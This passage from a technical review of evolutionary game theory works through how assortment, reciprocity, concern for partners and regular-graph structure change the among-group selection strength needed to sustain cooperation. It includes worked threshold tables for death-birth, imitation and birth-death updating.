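The appendix rule is the consistent one because it measures payoffs the same way at both levels. Using the average payoff per round at both levels gives the same result, and direct reciprocity then has the same payoffs as indirect reciprocity with q = δ. The other rule would fit a population in which individuals reproduce according to their total payoffs and groups according to their average payoff per round, but in the model the group payoff is the average of the individual payoffs.

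The choice affects which populations keep their cooperators. In the running example with δ = 0.2, the consistent threshold is 2.8 and the other is 3.5, so the two rules disagree about whether cooperation survives at λ = 3. Both are still below 4, and both fall to zero at δ = 2/3. (The preprint also lists direct reciprocity as increasing a lone defector's advantage. In the payoffs above, the advantage falls as δ rises whenever b > c.)

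### Giving weight to the partner's payoff

Individuals may also act as if part of their partner's payoff were their own. This is a common way to represent the effect of relatedness. Cooney gives an individual's own payoff the weight 1/(1 + F) and its partner's the weight F/(1 + F), so that F = 0 is pure self-interest and F = 1 is equal concern for both. A lone defector gets b while its cooperating partner loses c, so its effective payoff is (b − Fc)/(1 + F). Cooperators who meet each other still have b − c. The defector's advantage is then (c − Fb)/(1 + F), and

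λ* = θ(c − Fb)/[(1 + F)(b − c)].

Counting part of each partner's payoff only moves payoffs around within pairs, so it leaves the group's average unchanged at every composition. With F = 0.2, the threshold in the example is about 2.3, lower than the 2.8 for r = 0.2. The extra reduction comes from the factor 1 + F. The averaging shrinks the differences that individual selection acts on but not the differences among groups.

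### Why the effect has one sign

An all-defector group earns nothing in any of these games, so the threshold can be written as

λ* = θ × (what a lone defector earns among cooperators / what cooperators earn together − 1).

In the well-mixed example, a lone defector earns 1.5 and the cooperators earn 0.5. The ratio of these payoffs is 3, so λ* is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. Assortment with r = 0.2 lowers the defector's payoff to 1.2 and the ratio to 2.4, as does indirect reciprocity with q = 0.2. Direct reciprocity with δ = 0.2 also lowers the ratio to 2.4, but it does so by raising the cooperators' payoff to 0.625 while the defector still earns 1.5. Concern for the partner with F = 0.2 lowers the defector's effective payoff to about 1.08 and the ratio to about 2.17.

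A larger r, q or F reduces the numerator and leaves the denominator alone. A larger δ increases the denominator and leaves the numerator alone. The ratio falls in every case, and so does λ*, until cooperators no longer need among-group selection to resist defectors. (On graphs, the ratio can go either way.)

| Mechanism | One group: b/c must exceed | Competing groups: b/c must exceed | λ* in the example, with the parameter at 0.2 |
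|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | no ratio is enough | 1 + θ/λ | 4 |
| Assortment, r | 1/r | 1 + (1 − r)θ/(λ + rθ) | 2.8 |
| Indirect reciprocity, q | 1/q | 1 + (1 − q)θ/(λ + qθ) | 2.8 |
| Direct reciprocity, δ | 1/δ | 1 + (1 − δ)θ/(λ + δθ) | 2.8 |
| Concern for partner, F | 1/F | 1 + (1 − F)θ/[(1 + F)λ + Fθ] | 2.3 |

A value of 0.2 represents different amounts of help in different rows. For direct reciprocity, it means 80% of pairs play only once, yet the threshold falls by 30%.

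Real populations may have several of these mechanisms at once, and their effects do not generally add. If r and q are both 0.2, a lone defector earns 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.96, and the threshold is 1.84, whereas adding the two separate reductions would give 1.6. More generally, Van Cleve and Akçay (2014) found in *Pathways to social evolution* that reciprocity, relatedness and the extra payoff from joint cooperation interact in ways that no simple index of assortment captures.

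### When strategies can change

All these thresholds come from models that compare two fixed strategies. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) let a range of reciprocal strategies evolve in simulated groups of 24. Partners took turns giving each other part of an endowment, and each gift doubled in value, which corresponds to b/c = 2. Most simulations of repeated play had 100 rounds. In the two-strategy model, a game averaging 100 rounds has δ = 0.99, and cooperators could persist in a single group if δ were just above 0.5.

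In the simulations, repeated play alone sustained cooperation only when the set of possible strategies was very narrow. With a wider set, strategies that answered generosity with more generosity spread at first. Once everyone was giving a lot, these strategies could hardly give more, so small differences among them barely affected payoffs and chance changes accumulated. This allowed "ambiguous" strategies to spread, which respond to small gifts by giving more and to large gifts by giving less. Strategies that always gave less than they received then replaced the ambiguous ones, and cooperation collapsed. Playing 1,000 rounds instead of 100 made little or no difference.

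Competition between groups alone also failed under most conditions, partly because groups quickly became very similar. When the simulations combined group competition with repeated play, it could keep the ambiguous strategies in check, often even in conditions where it would not have sustained cooperation by itself. The strategies that evolved often cooperated with members of the same group but not with outsiders. Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment in Papua New Guinea, where people played the game once with a member of their own group or an outsider. This result fits their account, but it is indirect evidence about past selection, since people also learn from those around them how to treat insiders and outsiders.

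The simulations support the claim that reciprocity and group competition can together sustain cooperation when neither can alone. They give less support to the one-group column of the table. Reciprocators can resist unconditional defectors when b/c > 1/δ, but a population that easily meets this condition may still lose cooperation to strategies that the two-strategy model leaves out. Among-group selection may therefore be necessary even where the formula for λ* gives zero.

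## How a graph changes selection inside a group

Under assortment, cooperators receive more help than defectors, but both types still compete for places anywhere in the group. On a graph, competition is local too. A cooperator helps its neighbours, and their offspring may then take its place. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) accounted for both local help and local competition in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*. They showed that the share of cooperators on a k-regular graph follows a replicator equation like that of a well-mixed group, but with different payoffs when a cooperator meets a defector.

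### Reducing the graph to two numbers

Individuals' payoffs depend on where the cooperators are on the graph, which the share of cooperators, x, does not determine. A group of 100 with 50 cooperators has about 10²⁹ possible arrangements. Ohtsuki and Nowak use two approximations that let them describe the group with only x and one other number.

One is weak selection, which means that an individual's total payoff from its k neighbours is multiplied by a small number w before it affects fitness. If w were zero, cooperators and defectors would reproduce equally well and x would have no tendency to rise or fall, but births and deaths would still rearrange the neighbourhoods. For small w, x therefore changes slowly, at a rate proportional to w, while the make-up of neighbourhoods changes at a rate that hardly depends on w. The neighbourhoods settle into a typical pattern long before x has changed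 much, so we can work out this pattern as if x were constant.

The other is pair approximation, which tracks pairs of neighbours and ignores larger patterns. Let q(C|D) be the probability that a randomly chosen neighbour of a defector is a cooperator, and define q(C|C), q(D|C) and q(D|D) in the same way. The approximation assumes that, once the types of an individual's direct neighbours are given, its own type does not depend on their other neighbours. For example, if one neighbour of a defector is a cooperator, each of the defector's other neighbours is still a cooperator with probability q(C|D).

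This fails if two neighbours of the same individual are also neighbours of each other, because they then influence each other directly. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) therefore lists three requirements: an infinite population, the same number of neighbours for everyone, and no triangles. Large random regular graphs come close to meeting them because short loops become rarer as the graph grows.

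Every link from a cooperator to a defector is also a link from a defector to a cooperator, so

x q(D|C) = (1 − x) q(C|D).

With this identity, x and any one of the four probabilities determine the other three.

### Why like individuals cluster

Offspring live next to their parents, so every newborn, whether cooperator or defector, has at least one neighbour of its own type. Clusters form even if neither type has an advantage.

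To find out how strong the clustering is, we can count the pairs of neighbouring cooperators under death-birth updating with w = 0. Suppose a defector dies and the offspring of a neighbouring cooperator takes its place. The newcomer has its parent as one cooperating neighbour, and each of the other k − 1 neighbours is a cooperator with probability q(C|D). On average, the group gains 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D) cooperator pairs. Now suppose a cooperator dies and the offspring of a neighbouring defector takes its place. The parent is a defector and was never part of a cooperator pair, so the group loses (k − 1)q(C|C) pairs on average. Without selection, the two replacements are equally frequent, and the number of pairs stops changing when

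(k − 1)q(C|C) = 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D).

In words, among k − 1 neighbours a cooperator has on average one more cooperator than a defector has. Combining this with the identity for mixed links gives

q(C|D) = x(k − 2)/(k − 1) and q(C|C) = x(k − 2)/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1).

The other update rules lead to the same values. If half the group cooperates and k = 4, two-thirds of a cooperator's neighbours are cooperators, compared with one-third of a defector's. Even if only 1% of the group cooperates, 34% of a cooperator's neighbours are cooperators. Nowak and colleagues call such a patch of rare individuals an invasion cluster. Under weak selection, about half of the first invaders die and the other half reproduce, leaving offspring beside them.

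The formulas also show why k must be at least 3. With k = 2, the graph is a ring and q(C|D) would be zero. Cooperators and defectors would then hardly ever be neighbours, so selection would have almost no effect in this approximation.

These are the meeting probabilities of the assortment model with r = 1/(k − 1). On a graph, r stays the same however rare a type is, because offspring stay close to their parents. If the graph's only effect were to make like individuals meet more often, cooperators would spread in the donation game whenever b/c > 1/r = k − 1, under any update rule.

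With k = 4, b = 3.5 and c = 1, cooperators earn about 0.17 more per interaction than defectors, averaged over the whole group, yet their share falls under all three update rules. The group average includes many individuals who never compete with each other, while selection on a graph depends on the payoffs of those who do.

### Why the order of birth and death matters

Take a cooperator and a defector that compete for a dead neighbour's place under death-birth updating, in the donation game. Both got the same benefit from that neighbour. Among its other k − 1 neighbours, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator than the defector has, and this is worth b. But the cooperator also pays c for each of its k neighbours. Its total payoff is therefore higher by b − kc, and cooperators spread if

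b/c > k.

Under birth-death updating, the share of cooperators changes only if an offspring replaces a neighbour of the other type, so we compare a cooperator with a defector next to it. On average, the cooperator again has one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also has this cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore have the same number of cooperating neighbours on average and receive the same benefits. The cooperator still loses kc, so selection works against it however large b is. Helping a neighbour also makes it more likely that the neighbour's offspring will replace the cooperator itself. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator's help cannot hasten its own replacement, because deaths occur at random.

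Imitation combines both comparisons. An individual that reviews its strategy compares its neighbours with one another, which favours cooperators if b > kc, and also compares them with itself. When it compares itself with a neighbour of the other type, the benefits cancel as they do under birth-death updating, and only the cost kc remains. Averaged over the group, the two comparisons count in the proportion k to 2. Their sum is k(b − kc) − 2kc = k[b − (k + 2)c], so cooperators spread if

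b/c > k + 2.

Ohtsuki and colleagues attribute the stricter condition to the edges of clusters, where a defector earns more than a cooperator and so is less likely to give up its strategy.

The distance between competitors on the graph therefore matters. In *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024) show that individuals compete with their neighbours' neighbours under death-birth updating but with their direct neighbours under pairwise comparison. In pairwise comparison, an individual considers one random neighbour and is more likely to copy that neighbour if its payoff is higher. Ohtsuki and Nowak found that this rule leads to the same equation as birth-death updating, although it involves no births or deaths.

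### The payoff shift

For a game with an extra payoff d, the comparisons also depend on how many cooperators there are. Ohtsuki and Nowak's general result, after dropping a constant factor that changes only the speed, is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[π_C(x) − π_D(x) + Δ_k] = x(1 − x)(d·x − c + Δ_k).

A well-mixed group would follow the same equation if each meeting between a cooperator and a defector transferred Δ_k from the defector to the cooperator.

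| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Effective payoff to a cooperator | b − c + d | −c + Δ_k |
| Effective payoff to a defector | b − Δ_k | 0 |

A cooperator gains Δ_k in a share 1 − x of its meetings, and a defector loses Δ_k in a share x of its meetings. The difference between their payoffs therefore changes by (1 − x)Δ_k + xΔ_k = Δ_k, whatever the group's composition. Researchers call this change of payoffs the Ohtsuki–Nowak transformation. The term Δ_k represents the effects of clustering and local competition as if they were payoffs.

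The payoff shift depends on the update rule.

| Update rule | Payoff shift Δ_k |
|---|---|
| Death-birth | [d − 2c + k(b − c + d)] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)] |
| Imitation | [3(d − 2c) + k(b − c + d)] / [(k + 3)(k − 2)] |
| Birth-death | (d − 2c) / (k − 2) |

All three expressions have the form

Δ_k = [(b − c + d) − s(b + c)]/(k − 2),

where s is 1/(k + 1) for death-birth, 3/(k + 3) for imitation and 1 for birth-death updating. The term b − c + d is what two cooperators earn each, compared with nothing for two defectors. It favours cooperators because like individuals cluster, and it is the same under every rule. Ohtsuki and Nowak call this effect assortativeness. The term b + c is the difference in payoff when a defector meets a cooperator, since the defector gains b and the cooperator loses c. They call its effect spite, and it counts most when the two compete directly. With k = 4, s is 0.2 under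 death-birth, 0.43 under imitation and 1 under birth-death updating.

The shift is therefore always largest under death-birth updating and smallest under birth-death updating. Cooney (2020), in *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation*, derives the same order for death-birth and imitation updating, but its summary sentence has "BD" where the formulas require "DB". As k grows, all three shifts approach zero and the equation approaches the well-mixed one.

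In the donation game, the sum −c + Δ_k has the same sign at every x. The table shows this sum for k = 4 and c = 1.

| Group | −c + Δ_k | b = 1.5 | b = 5 | b = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | −c | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Death-birth | k(b − kc)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)] | −1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Imitation | k[b − (k + 2)c]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)] | −1.29 | −0.29 | 0.29 |
| Birth-death | −kc/(k − 2) | −2 | −2 | −2 |

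Cooperators take over if the value is positive and disappear if it is negative, which agrees with the rules obtained by counting neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues had reached the same conditions by asking whether a single cooperator takes over a large finite population more often than it would by chance. With b = 1.5, death-birth updating on this graph gives the same value as a well-mixed group, because the gain from clustering equals the loss from local competition. With b = 5 under imitation, the graph weakens selection against cooperators without reversing it. Cooperators would still disappear in a single group, but the weaker selection can matter when groups also compete.

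### Graphs that turn one game into another

When d is not zero, d·x − c + Δ_k changes with x, and a graph can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a different game. Ohtsuki and Nowak give two examples with death-birth updating and k = 3. In the notation used here, the first has b = 7, c = 1 and d = −2. Defectors would win in a well-mixed group, but Δ_3 = 2 makes the expression 1 − 2x, so cooperators increase when they make up less than half the group and decrease when they make up more, as in a hawk-dove game. The second has b = c = 8 and d = 7. Δ_3 is 3 and the expression is 7x − 5, so cooperators take over if they start above five-sevenths of the group and vanish if they start below, as in a stag hunt.

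A graph can also reduce cooperation in games where a well-mixed group keeps some cooperators. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on a blocked road. If either clears it, both get home, which is worth b to each. The work costs c if one driver does it alone and c/2 each if they share it. This is a hawk-dove game, so a well-mixed group settles at a mix of the two strategies. Under birth-death updating, the graph lowers the share of cooperators in this mix if b/c < 3/2 and raises it if b/c is higher. Under death-birth and imitation updating, the graph always raises it. Simulations by Hauert and Doebeli had already shown that spatial structure can inhibit cooperation in this game, under a rule close to birth-death. They did not use weak selection, so they support only the direction of the effect.

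### Games with several players and games that change

The rule b/c > k applies to pairs playing one fixed donation game. Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, extended the death-birth analysis to individuals who each take part in k games with several players. If a cooperator bears a cost c per game and gives b to each of the other players in it, selection still favours cooperation when b/c > k, but k is now the number of games rather than the number of neighbours. In three-player games, each individual has 2k neighbours and a cooperator gives a total benefit of 2b per game. The ratio of total benefit to cost must therefore exceed 2k, which is again the number of neighbours.

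The condition differs in a public goods game, where contributors get back part of what they contribute. Suppose three players share the proceeds equally and each contribution of cost c produces b in total. In a well-mixed group, contributing benefits the contributor only if b/c > 3. Under death-birth updating, Sheng and colleagues' formula reduces to b/c > 3k/(k + 1), which is 2.4 for k = 4 and never exceeds 3. The threshold falls to about 1.7 if each additional contribution in a game produces 1.5 times as much as the one before, and rises to about 3.6 if each produces half as much.

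Under pairwise comparison, a graph does not help cooperators in this way. Wang and colleagues (2024) consider a game in which each individual and its k neighbours contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied by r before all k + 1 players share it. Cooperators spread only if r > k + 1, as in a well-mixed group. Above that threshold, contributors get back more than they put in even if nobody else contributes.

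The same study adds a third strategy, contributing and also paying to fine defectors, which can change this result. With k = 4, r = 3, a contribution of 1 and a cost of 0.7 for each defector punished, a fine above about 4.6 eliminates defectors on the graph from every mixed start. In a well-mixed group, no fine, however large, does this. Mild fines, however, work less well on the graph than in a well-mixed group.

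The game may also vary, for example with the seasons. For death-birth updating, Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, scale each game so that two cooperators earn 1 and two defectors earn 0, then replace the payoffs of a single game with averages over all the games that neighbours play. For donation games, their condition for cooperation is that the average of c/(b − c) is below 1/(k − 1). Suppose k = 4 and neighbours spend half their time in a game with b/c = 3 and half in one with b/c = 11. The average is 0.3, just below one-third, so selection favours cooperation even though it would not if they always played the first game. If the second game had b/c = 7, the average would be exactly one-third, and selection would favour neither cooperation nor defection, even though the mean benefit-to-cost ratio would be 5, above the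 single-game threshold of 4.

*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) covers games that change depending on what the players do, unlike these variable games. Under death-birth updating, cooperators become more likely than defectors to take over at a lower benefit-to-cost ratio if past behaviour fully determines which of two donation games comes next.

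### The payoff of a whole group

Among-group selection depends on the average payoff in each group. Cooney calculated this average from the original payoffs and the neighbour probabilities, because the shifted payoffs don't capture how the graph changes it. When a cooperator meets a defector, their shifted payoffs add up to (−c + Δ_k) + (b − Δ_k) = b − c, the same total as before the shift. Averaging the shifted payoffs over a well-mixed group therefore gives G(x), the same result as without a graph. But clustering changes how often cooperators meet each other, which can change the group's average payoff.

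Each cooperator adds b − c to the total in every interaction, whoever its partner is. It also receives d if the partner is a cooperator, which happens with probability q(C|C). Counting payoffs per interaction, as in the well-mixed case, the group averages

G_k(x) = (b − c)x + d·x·q(C|C).

Substituting the value of q(C|C) and collecting terms gives

G_k(x) = [(k − 2)/(k − 1)]G(x) + [1/(k − 1)](b − c + d)x.

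This is a weighted average of the well-mixed group payoff and a straight line from the payoff of an all-defector group to that of an all-cooperator group. The two have equal weight when k = 3, and the well-mixed payoff has 90% of the weight when k = 11. G_k(x) is the same under all three update rules because they produce the same clustering.

In the donation game, G(x) is already a straight line, so the graph does not change the group payoff. Clustering changes who receives the benefits but not their total. Cooperators meet each other more often on a graph, so mixed groups earn more than they would if well-mixed when d is positive, and less when d is negative. With b = 3, c = 1 and d = −1.5, a group in which half the members cooperate averages 0.625 when well-mixed and 0.4375 on a graph with k = 3. The share of cooperators that maximizes the average payoff also rises, from 67% to 83%.

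A graph does not change G at x = 0 or x = 1, because it makes no difference who meets whom in a group with only one type. G(x) and the straight line are both 0 at x = 0 and both b − c + d at x = 1, so G_k(0) = G(0) and G_k(1) = G(1) for every k. As long as defectors still win inside every mixed group, the gain from among-group selection in the formula for λ* is therefore the same as in well-mixed groups, and a graph can change the threshold only through Δ_k.

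## When a graph lowers the threshold and when it raises it

### One change to the formula

In well-mixed groups playing a prisoner's dilemma, λ* = θ(c − d)/(b − c + d). A graph leaves the denominator unchanged but reduces the rare defector's advantage in the numerator, c − d, by the payoff shift Δ_k. As long as defectors still win inside every mixed group, Cooney therefore found

λ*_k = θ(c − d − Δ_k)/(b − c + d).

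A graph lowers the threshold if Δ_k is positive and raises it if Δ_k is negative. (These values keep the time scale of Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation, and measuring time differently would change them.)

The sign of Δ_k depends on the update rule. Under death-birth updating, its numerator is k(b − c + d) − (2c − d), so the graph helps when

k > (2c − d)/(b − c + d).

Under imitation, the term 2c − d counts three times, and the graph helps when

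k > 3(2c − d)/(b − c + d).

Under birth-death updating, Δ_k = (d − 2c)/(k − 2), which is positive only if d exceeds 2c. In a prisoner's dilemma d is less than c, so with this rule every k-regular graph raises the threshold.

Both conditions contain the ratio K = (2c − d)/(b − c + d). Its numerator is the sum of two payoff differences. A lone defector earns c − d more than the cooperators around it, and a lone cooperator earns c less than the defectors around it. Of these, only c − d appears in the well-mixed threshold, because a cooperator in a large, nearly all-cooperator group hardly ever meets a defector. On a graph, some of the cooperators that compete with a rare defector are also its neighbours, so a cooperator's loss to a defector matters too.

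K falls quickly as the extra payoff d rises. With b = 1.5, c = 1 and d = 0, K is 4, so a death-birth graph with k = 3 raises the threshold. With d = 0.25, K is about 2.3, and the same graph lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.67 when θ = 2. A large enough d can remove the threshold. For example, a death-birth graph with k = 3 turns the game with b = c = 8 and d = 7 into a stag hunt. When θ = 2, sustaining cooperation in well-mixed groups requires λ above 0.29, but on the graph any positive λ is enough, provided some groups start with more than five-sevenths cooperators.

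### A donation game with a low benefit

In the running example, with b = 1.5, c = 1 and θ = 2, the thresholds are as follows.

| Neighbours, k | Death-birth | Imitation | Birth-death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.50 | 7.00 | 12.00 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 5.14 | 8.00 |
| 7 | 3.85 | 4.20 | 5.60 |
| 10 | 3.86 | 4.04 | 5.00 |
| 12 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 4.80 |
| 24 | 3.93 | 3.96 | 4.36 |
| Well-mixed | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

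Under death-birth updating, the threshold is above the well-mixed value at small k, equals it at k = 4, reaches its minimum at k = 7 and then slowly rises back towards a value of 4. Imitation updating produces the same pattern at larger k, with the threshold equalling the well-mixed value at k = 12 and reaching its minimum at k = 24. Under birth-death updating, the threshold falls towards 4 as k grows but never reaches it.

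The differences among the update rules are largest at k = 3, where they come from how fast defectors spread in a nearly all-cooperator group. In a well-mixed group, cooperators fall from 99.9% to half in about 6.9 units of time. On a graph with k = 3, this takes about 6.1 units under death-birth updating, 3.9 under imitation and 2.3 under birth-death. All-cooperator groups have the same payoff advantage in each case, so among-group selection has to be stronger where cooperators decline faster.

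The average share of cooperators is still 1 minus the ratio of the threshold to λ, because a graph does not change the group payoff in a donation game. At λ = 5, the share is 20% in well-mixed groups, 10% on a graph with death-birth updating and k = 3, and 23% on one with k = 7. With k = 3 and either of the other two update rules, no cooperators remain.

Assortment and reciprocity always lower the threshold, but a graph can raise it because local competition can outweigh the benefit of clustering. With k = 3, cooperators and defectors meet their own type as often as they would under assortment with r = 1/2. Assortment of that strength would lower the threshold in this game from 4 to 1, but the graph under death-birth updating raises it to 4.5. With k = 7, the corresponding assortment would lower the threshold to 3, while the graph lowers it only to 3.85.

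### Why a moderate number of neighbours can be best

For a donation game under death-birth updating, the payoff shift is

Δ_k = [(b − c) − (b + c)/(k + 1)]/(k − 2).

Inside the brackets, b − c is the benefit of clustering and (b + c)/(k + 1) is the penalty from direct competition between cooperators and defectors. The penalty shrinks as k grows, because each neighbour is then a smaller part of the competition. Dividing by k − 2 also weakens the graph's overall effect, good or bad, as k grows.

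With b = 1.5 and c = 1, the benefit is 0.5 at every k. At k = 3 the penalty is 0.625, so the graph hinders cooperation. At k = 4 the penalty is also 0.5, so the two cancel. At k = 7 the penalty is about 0.31. The difference is 0.19, and dividing it by 5 gives a shift of 0.0375. At k = 10 the difference is larger, 0.27, but dividing it by 8 gives a smaller shift of 0.034. The best k is therefore large enough for clustering to outweigh direct competition but small enough for the graph to still affect the threshold.

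Treating k as a continuous variable and maximizing Δ_k gives the best value

k = K + √[(K − 2)(K + 1)],

which is close to 2K − 1/2 when K is large. For K = 4 this is 7.2, in agreement with the table. Under imitation the best value is 3K + √[(3K + 3)(3K − 2)], or 24.2 in the example. The best number of neighbours is thus roughly twice the number at which the graph begins to help.

The death-birth threshold is lowest at k = 3 if K is below 7/3, which for the donation game means b/c above 13/7, or about 1.86. With b = 2, c = 1 and θ = 2, the well-mixed threshold is 2 and the death-birth threshold simplifies to 2k/(k + 1). It is 1.5 at k = 3, 1.6 at k = 4 and 1.82 at k = 10, so here each additional neighbour makes cooperation harder to sustain. No single k is best for cooperation in general, even for one game, because the threshold also depends on the update rule. Under imitation, the same game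 has a threshold of 3 at k = 3, which falls to the well-mixed value of 2 at k = 6 and is lowest at k = 12, where it is 1.92.

The position of the threshold comes from the balance between clustering and direct competition. Cooney offers a different intuition for the intermediate optimum. In games where a group does best with a mix of cooperators and defectors, a moderate k allows more meetings between the two types, which raise the group's payoff. These meetings can affect how well a population does once it is above the threshold, but they cannot explain the threshold itself, because λ*_k depends only on the payoffs of all-cooperator and all-defector groups, in which the two types never meet. The intermediate optimum also appears in the donation game, where mixed groups have no special advantage and the graph does not affect their average payoff.

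### Graphs that help only when groups compete

Under the one-group rules, b/c > k for death-birth updating and b/c > k + 2 for imitation, having fewer neighbours always lowers the threshold. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) proved that these rules hold under weak selection on every large enough k-regular graph, for any fixed b, c and k not exactly at the threshold. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers have since found one-group conditions for any population structure.

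A graph reverses selection against cooperators when b/c > k, but it only has to weaken that selection to lower λ*. In the donation game, K = 2c/(b − c), so k > K means b/c > 1 + 2/k under death-birth updating. The corresponding condition under imitation is b/c > 1 + 6/k. Each graph therefore divides donation games into three ranges of b/c.

| Update rule and k | Graph raises λ* | Graph lowers λ*, but cooperators lose in one group | Cooperators win in one group |
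|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth, k = 3 | b/c below 1.67 | 1.67 to 3 | above 3 |
| Death-birth, k = 4 | below 1.5 | 1.5 to 4 | above 4 |
| Death-birth, k = 10 | below 1.2 | 1.2 to 10 | above 10 |
| Imitation, k = 3 | below 3 | 3 to 5 | above 5 |
| Imitation, k = 10 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 12 | above 12 |
| Birth-death, any k | every b/c | none | none |

The game with b = 2 and c = 1 falls in the middle range for death-birth updating with k = 3. In a single group on this graph, defectors always take over, because b/c is only 2. But the graph reduces their effective advantage over cooperators from 1 to 0.75, which lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.5. At λ = 1.75, competing groups therefore lose all their cooperators in the long run if they are well mixed, but about 14% of the population cooperates if the groups have this graph structure.

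The ranges also show why the one-group rule is a poor guide to the best k. Reducing k from 10 to 3 lets cooperators win single-group games with b/c between 3 and 10, which they would otherwise lose. But it also raises the lower boundary from 1.2 to 1.67, so the graph harms cooperation in games between these values instead of helping it. Analyzing single groups can't reveal this harm, because cooperators lose these low-benefit games in any single group on a graph under all three rules. Competing groups, however, can sustain cooperation even when b is only slightly larger than c.

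Cooney and colleagues write that a small neighbourhood may support cooperation at the individual level yet hurt it under multilevel selection. In donation games, these two effects can occur in different games but never in the same one. Under death-birth updating, a graph lets cooperators win within a single group if b/c exceeds k. In that case b/c also exceeds 1 + 2/k, so the graph never raises the threshold for the same game.

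### The benefit-to-cost rules

The same results can be stated as the smallest benefit-to-cost ratio that sustains cooperation for a given λ. Under death-birth updating, λ > λ*_k means that

λ(b − c)(k + 1)(k − 2) > θk(kc − b).

Dividing by c and collecting the terms that contain b/c gives the rule in the table below. The other two rules follow in the same way.

| Update rule | One group: b/c must exceed | Competing groups: b/c must exceed | Less than the well-mixed ratio when |
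|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | no ratio is enough | 1 + θ/λ | |
| Death-birth | k | 1 + k(k − 1)θ/[(k + 1)(k − 2)λ + kθ] | k > 2λ/θ |
| Imitation | k + 2 | 1 + k(k + 1)θ/[(k + 3)(k − 2)λ + kθ] | k > 6λ/θ |
| Birth-death | no ratio is enough | 1 + kθ/[(k − 2)λ] | never |

The rules for competing groups reduce to the one-group rules as λ goes to zero. As λ grows without limit, the b/c thresholds they set all approach 1, so very strong among-group selection can sustain cooperation on any of these graphs whenever b is larger than c.

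The sign of Δ_k depends only on the game and the graph. The conditions in the last column depend on λ and θ because they concern games that only just sustain cooperation in well-mixed groups. For the donation game, this means b/c = 1 + θ/λ. A death-birth graph helps this game if 1 + θ/λ > 1 + 2/k, which is the same as k > 2λ/θ. For imitation, replacing 2/k with 6/k gives k > 6λ/θ.

A graph can therefore fail the condition in the last column and still help cooperators in a particular game. With θ = 2 and λ = 10, the condition requires k to exceed 10, so a death-birth graph with k = 3 fails. This graph raises the required ratio from 1.2 to about 1.26, and games with ratios between these two values lose their cooperators. But in the game with b = 2 and c = 1, where the ratio is far above both values, the graph raises the average share of cooperators from 80% to 85%.

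For θ = 2, the required ratios under death-birth updating are as follows.

| λ | Well-mixed | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 7 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group only | none is enough | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 2.88 | 3.67 | 5.67 | 7.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.20 | 2.33 | 2.56 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 1.500 | 1.545 | 1.500 | 1.483 | 1.484 |
| 20 | 1.100 | 1.140 | 1.115 | 1.103 | 1.101 |

When among-group selection is weak, the graph makes a very large difference and the sparsest graph is best, much as in a single group. It remains best until λ reaches θ. Above that, the best k is roughly 4λ/θ, which is 7 or 8 for λ = 4 and about 40 for λ = 20. With λ = 20, however, a graph with k = 40 lowers the required ratio by only about 0.0001, while one with k = 3 raises it by 0.04. In a donation game with strong among-group selection, avoiding a very sparse graph therefore matters much more than finding the best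 one.

Imitation makes sparse graphs less favorable to cooperation even at moderate λ. With θ = 2 and λ = 1, the required ratio at k = 3 is 3, the same as in well-mixed groups. The lowest required ratio is 2.75, at k = 6 and k = 7. Under birth-death updating with k = 3, the required ratio is 7.

### When cooperators partly duplicate each other's work

Games with a negative d have a higher K than a donation game with the same b and c, so individuals need more neighbours before a graph lowers the threshold. Cooney works out one case in detail, with b = 2.5, c = 1 and d = −1. An all-cooperator group has an average payoff of only 0.5, and a well-mixed group's average payoff is highest with 75% cooperators. With θ = 2, the well-mixed threshold is 8.

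K is 6 in this game. Under death-birth updating, the threshold is 9.5 at k = 3, falls to the baseline of 8 at k = 6 and reaches its minimum of 7.91 at k = 11. Under imitation, it is 13 at k = 3, falls to 8 only at k = 18 and never drops below 7.97. Under birth-death updating, it is 20 at k = 3. A sparse graph can therefore raise the threshold considerably in this game, while the best graph lowers it by about 1%.

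For a given graph, Cooney divides all games with negative d into three regions according to the payoff shift.

- **Δ_k is negative.** The graph raises the threshold, and defectors still win inside every group.
- **Δ_k is between 0 and c.** The graph lowers the threshold, but defectors still win inside every group, so it helps only if groups compete.
- **Δ_k is above c.** Cooperators increase when they are rare, so even a single group keeps some of them.

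The game with b = 2.5, c = 1 and d = −1 is in the harmful region for death-birth graphs with k below 6 and in the middle region for k above 6. It never reaches the region where single groups keep cooperators, because Δ_k would have to exceed 1 and its largest value is 0.023. Under death-birth updating, the general condition for reaching that region is

b + d(k + 1)/k > kc,

which becomes the familiar b > kc when d = 0.

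Lowering b and c together can show all three regions on one graph. As long as b − c stays at 1.5 and d at −1, the average payoff at each group composition stays the same, both in well-mixed groups and on the graph, and only the individual advantage of defecting changes. The table is for death-birth updating with k = 3 and θ = 2.

| b | c | Well-mixed threshold | Threshold on the graph | A single group on the graph |
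|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 8 | 9.5 | loses all cooperators |
| 1.7 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 4.7 | loses all cooperators |
| 1.52 | 0.02 | 4.08 | 4.42 | settles at 9.5% cooperators |

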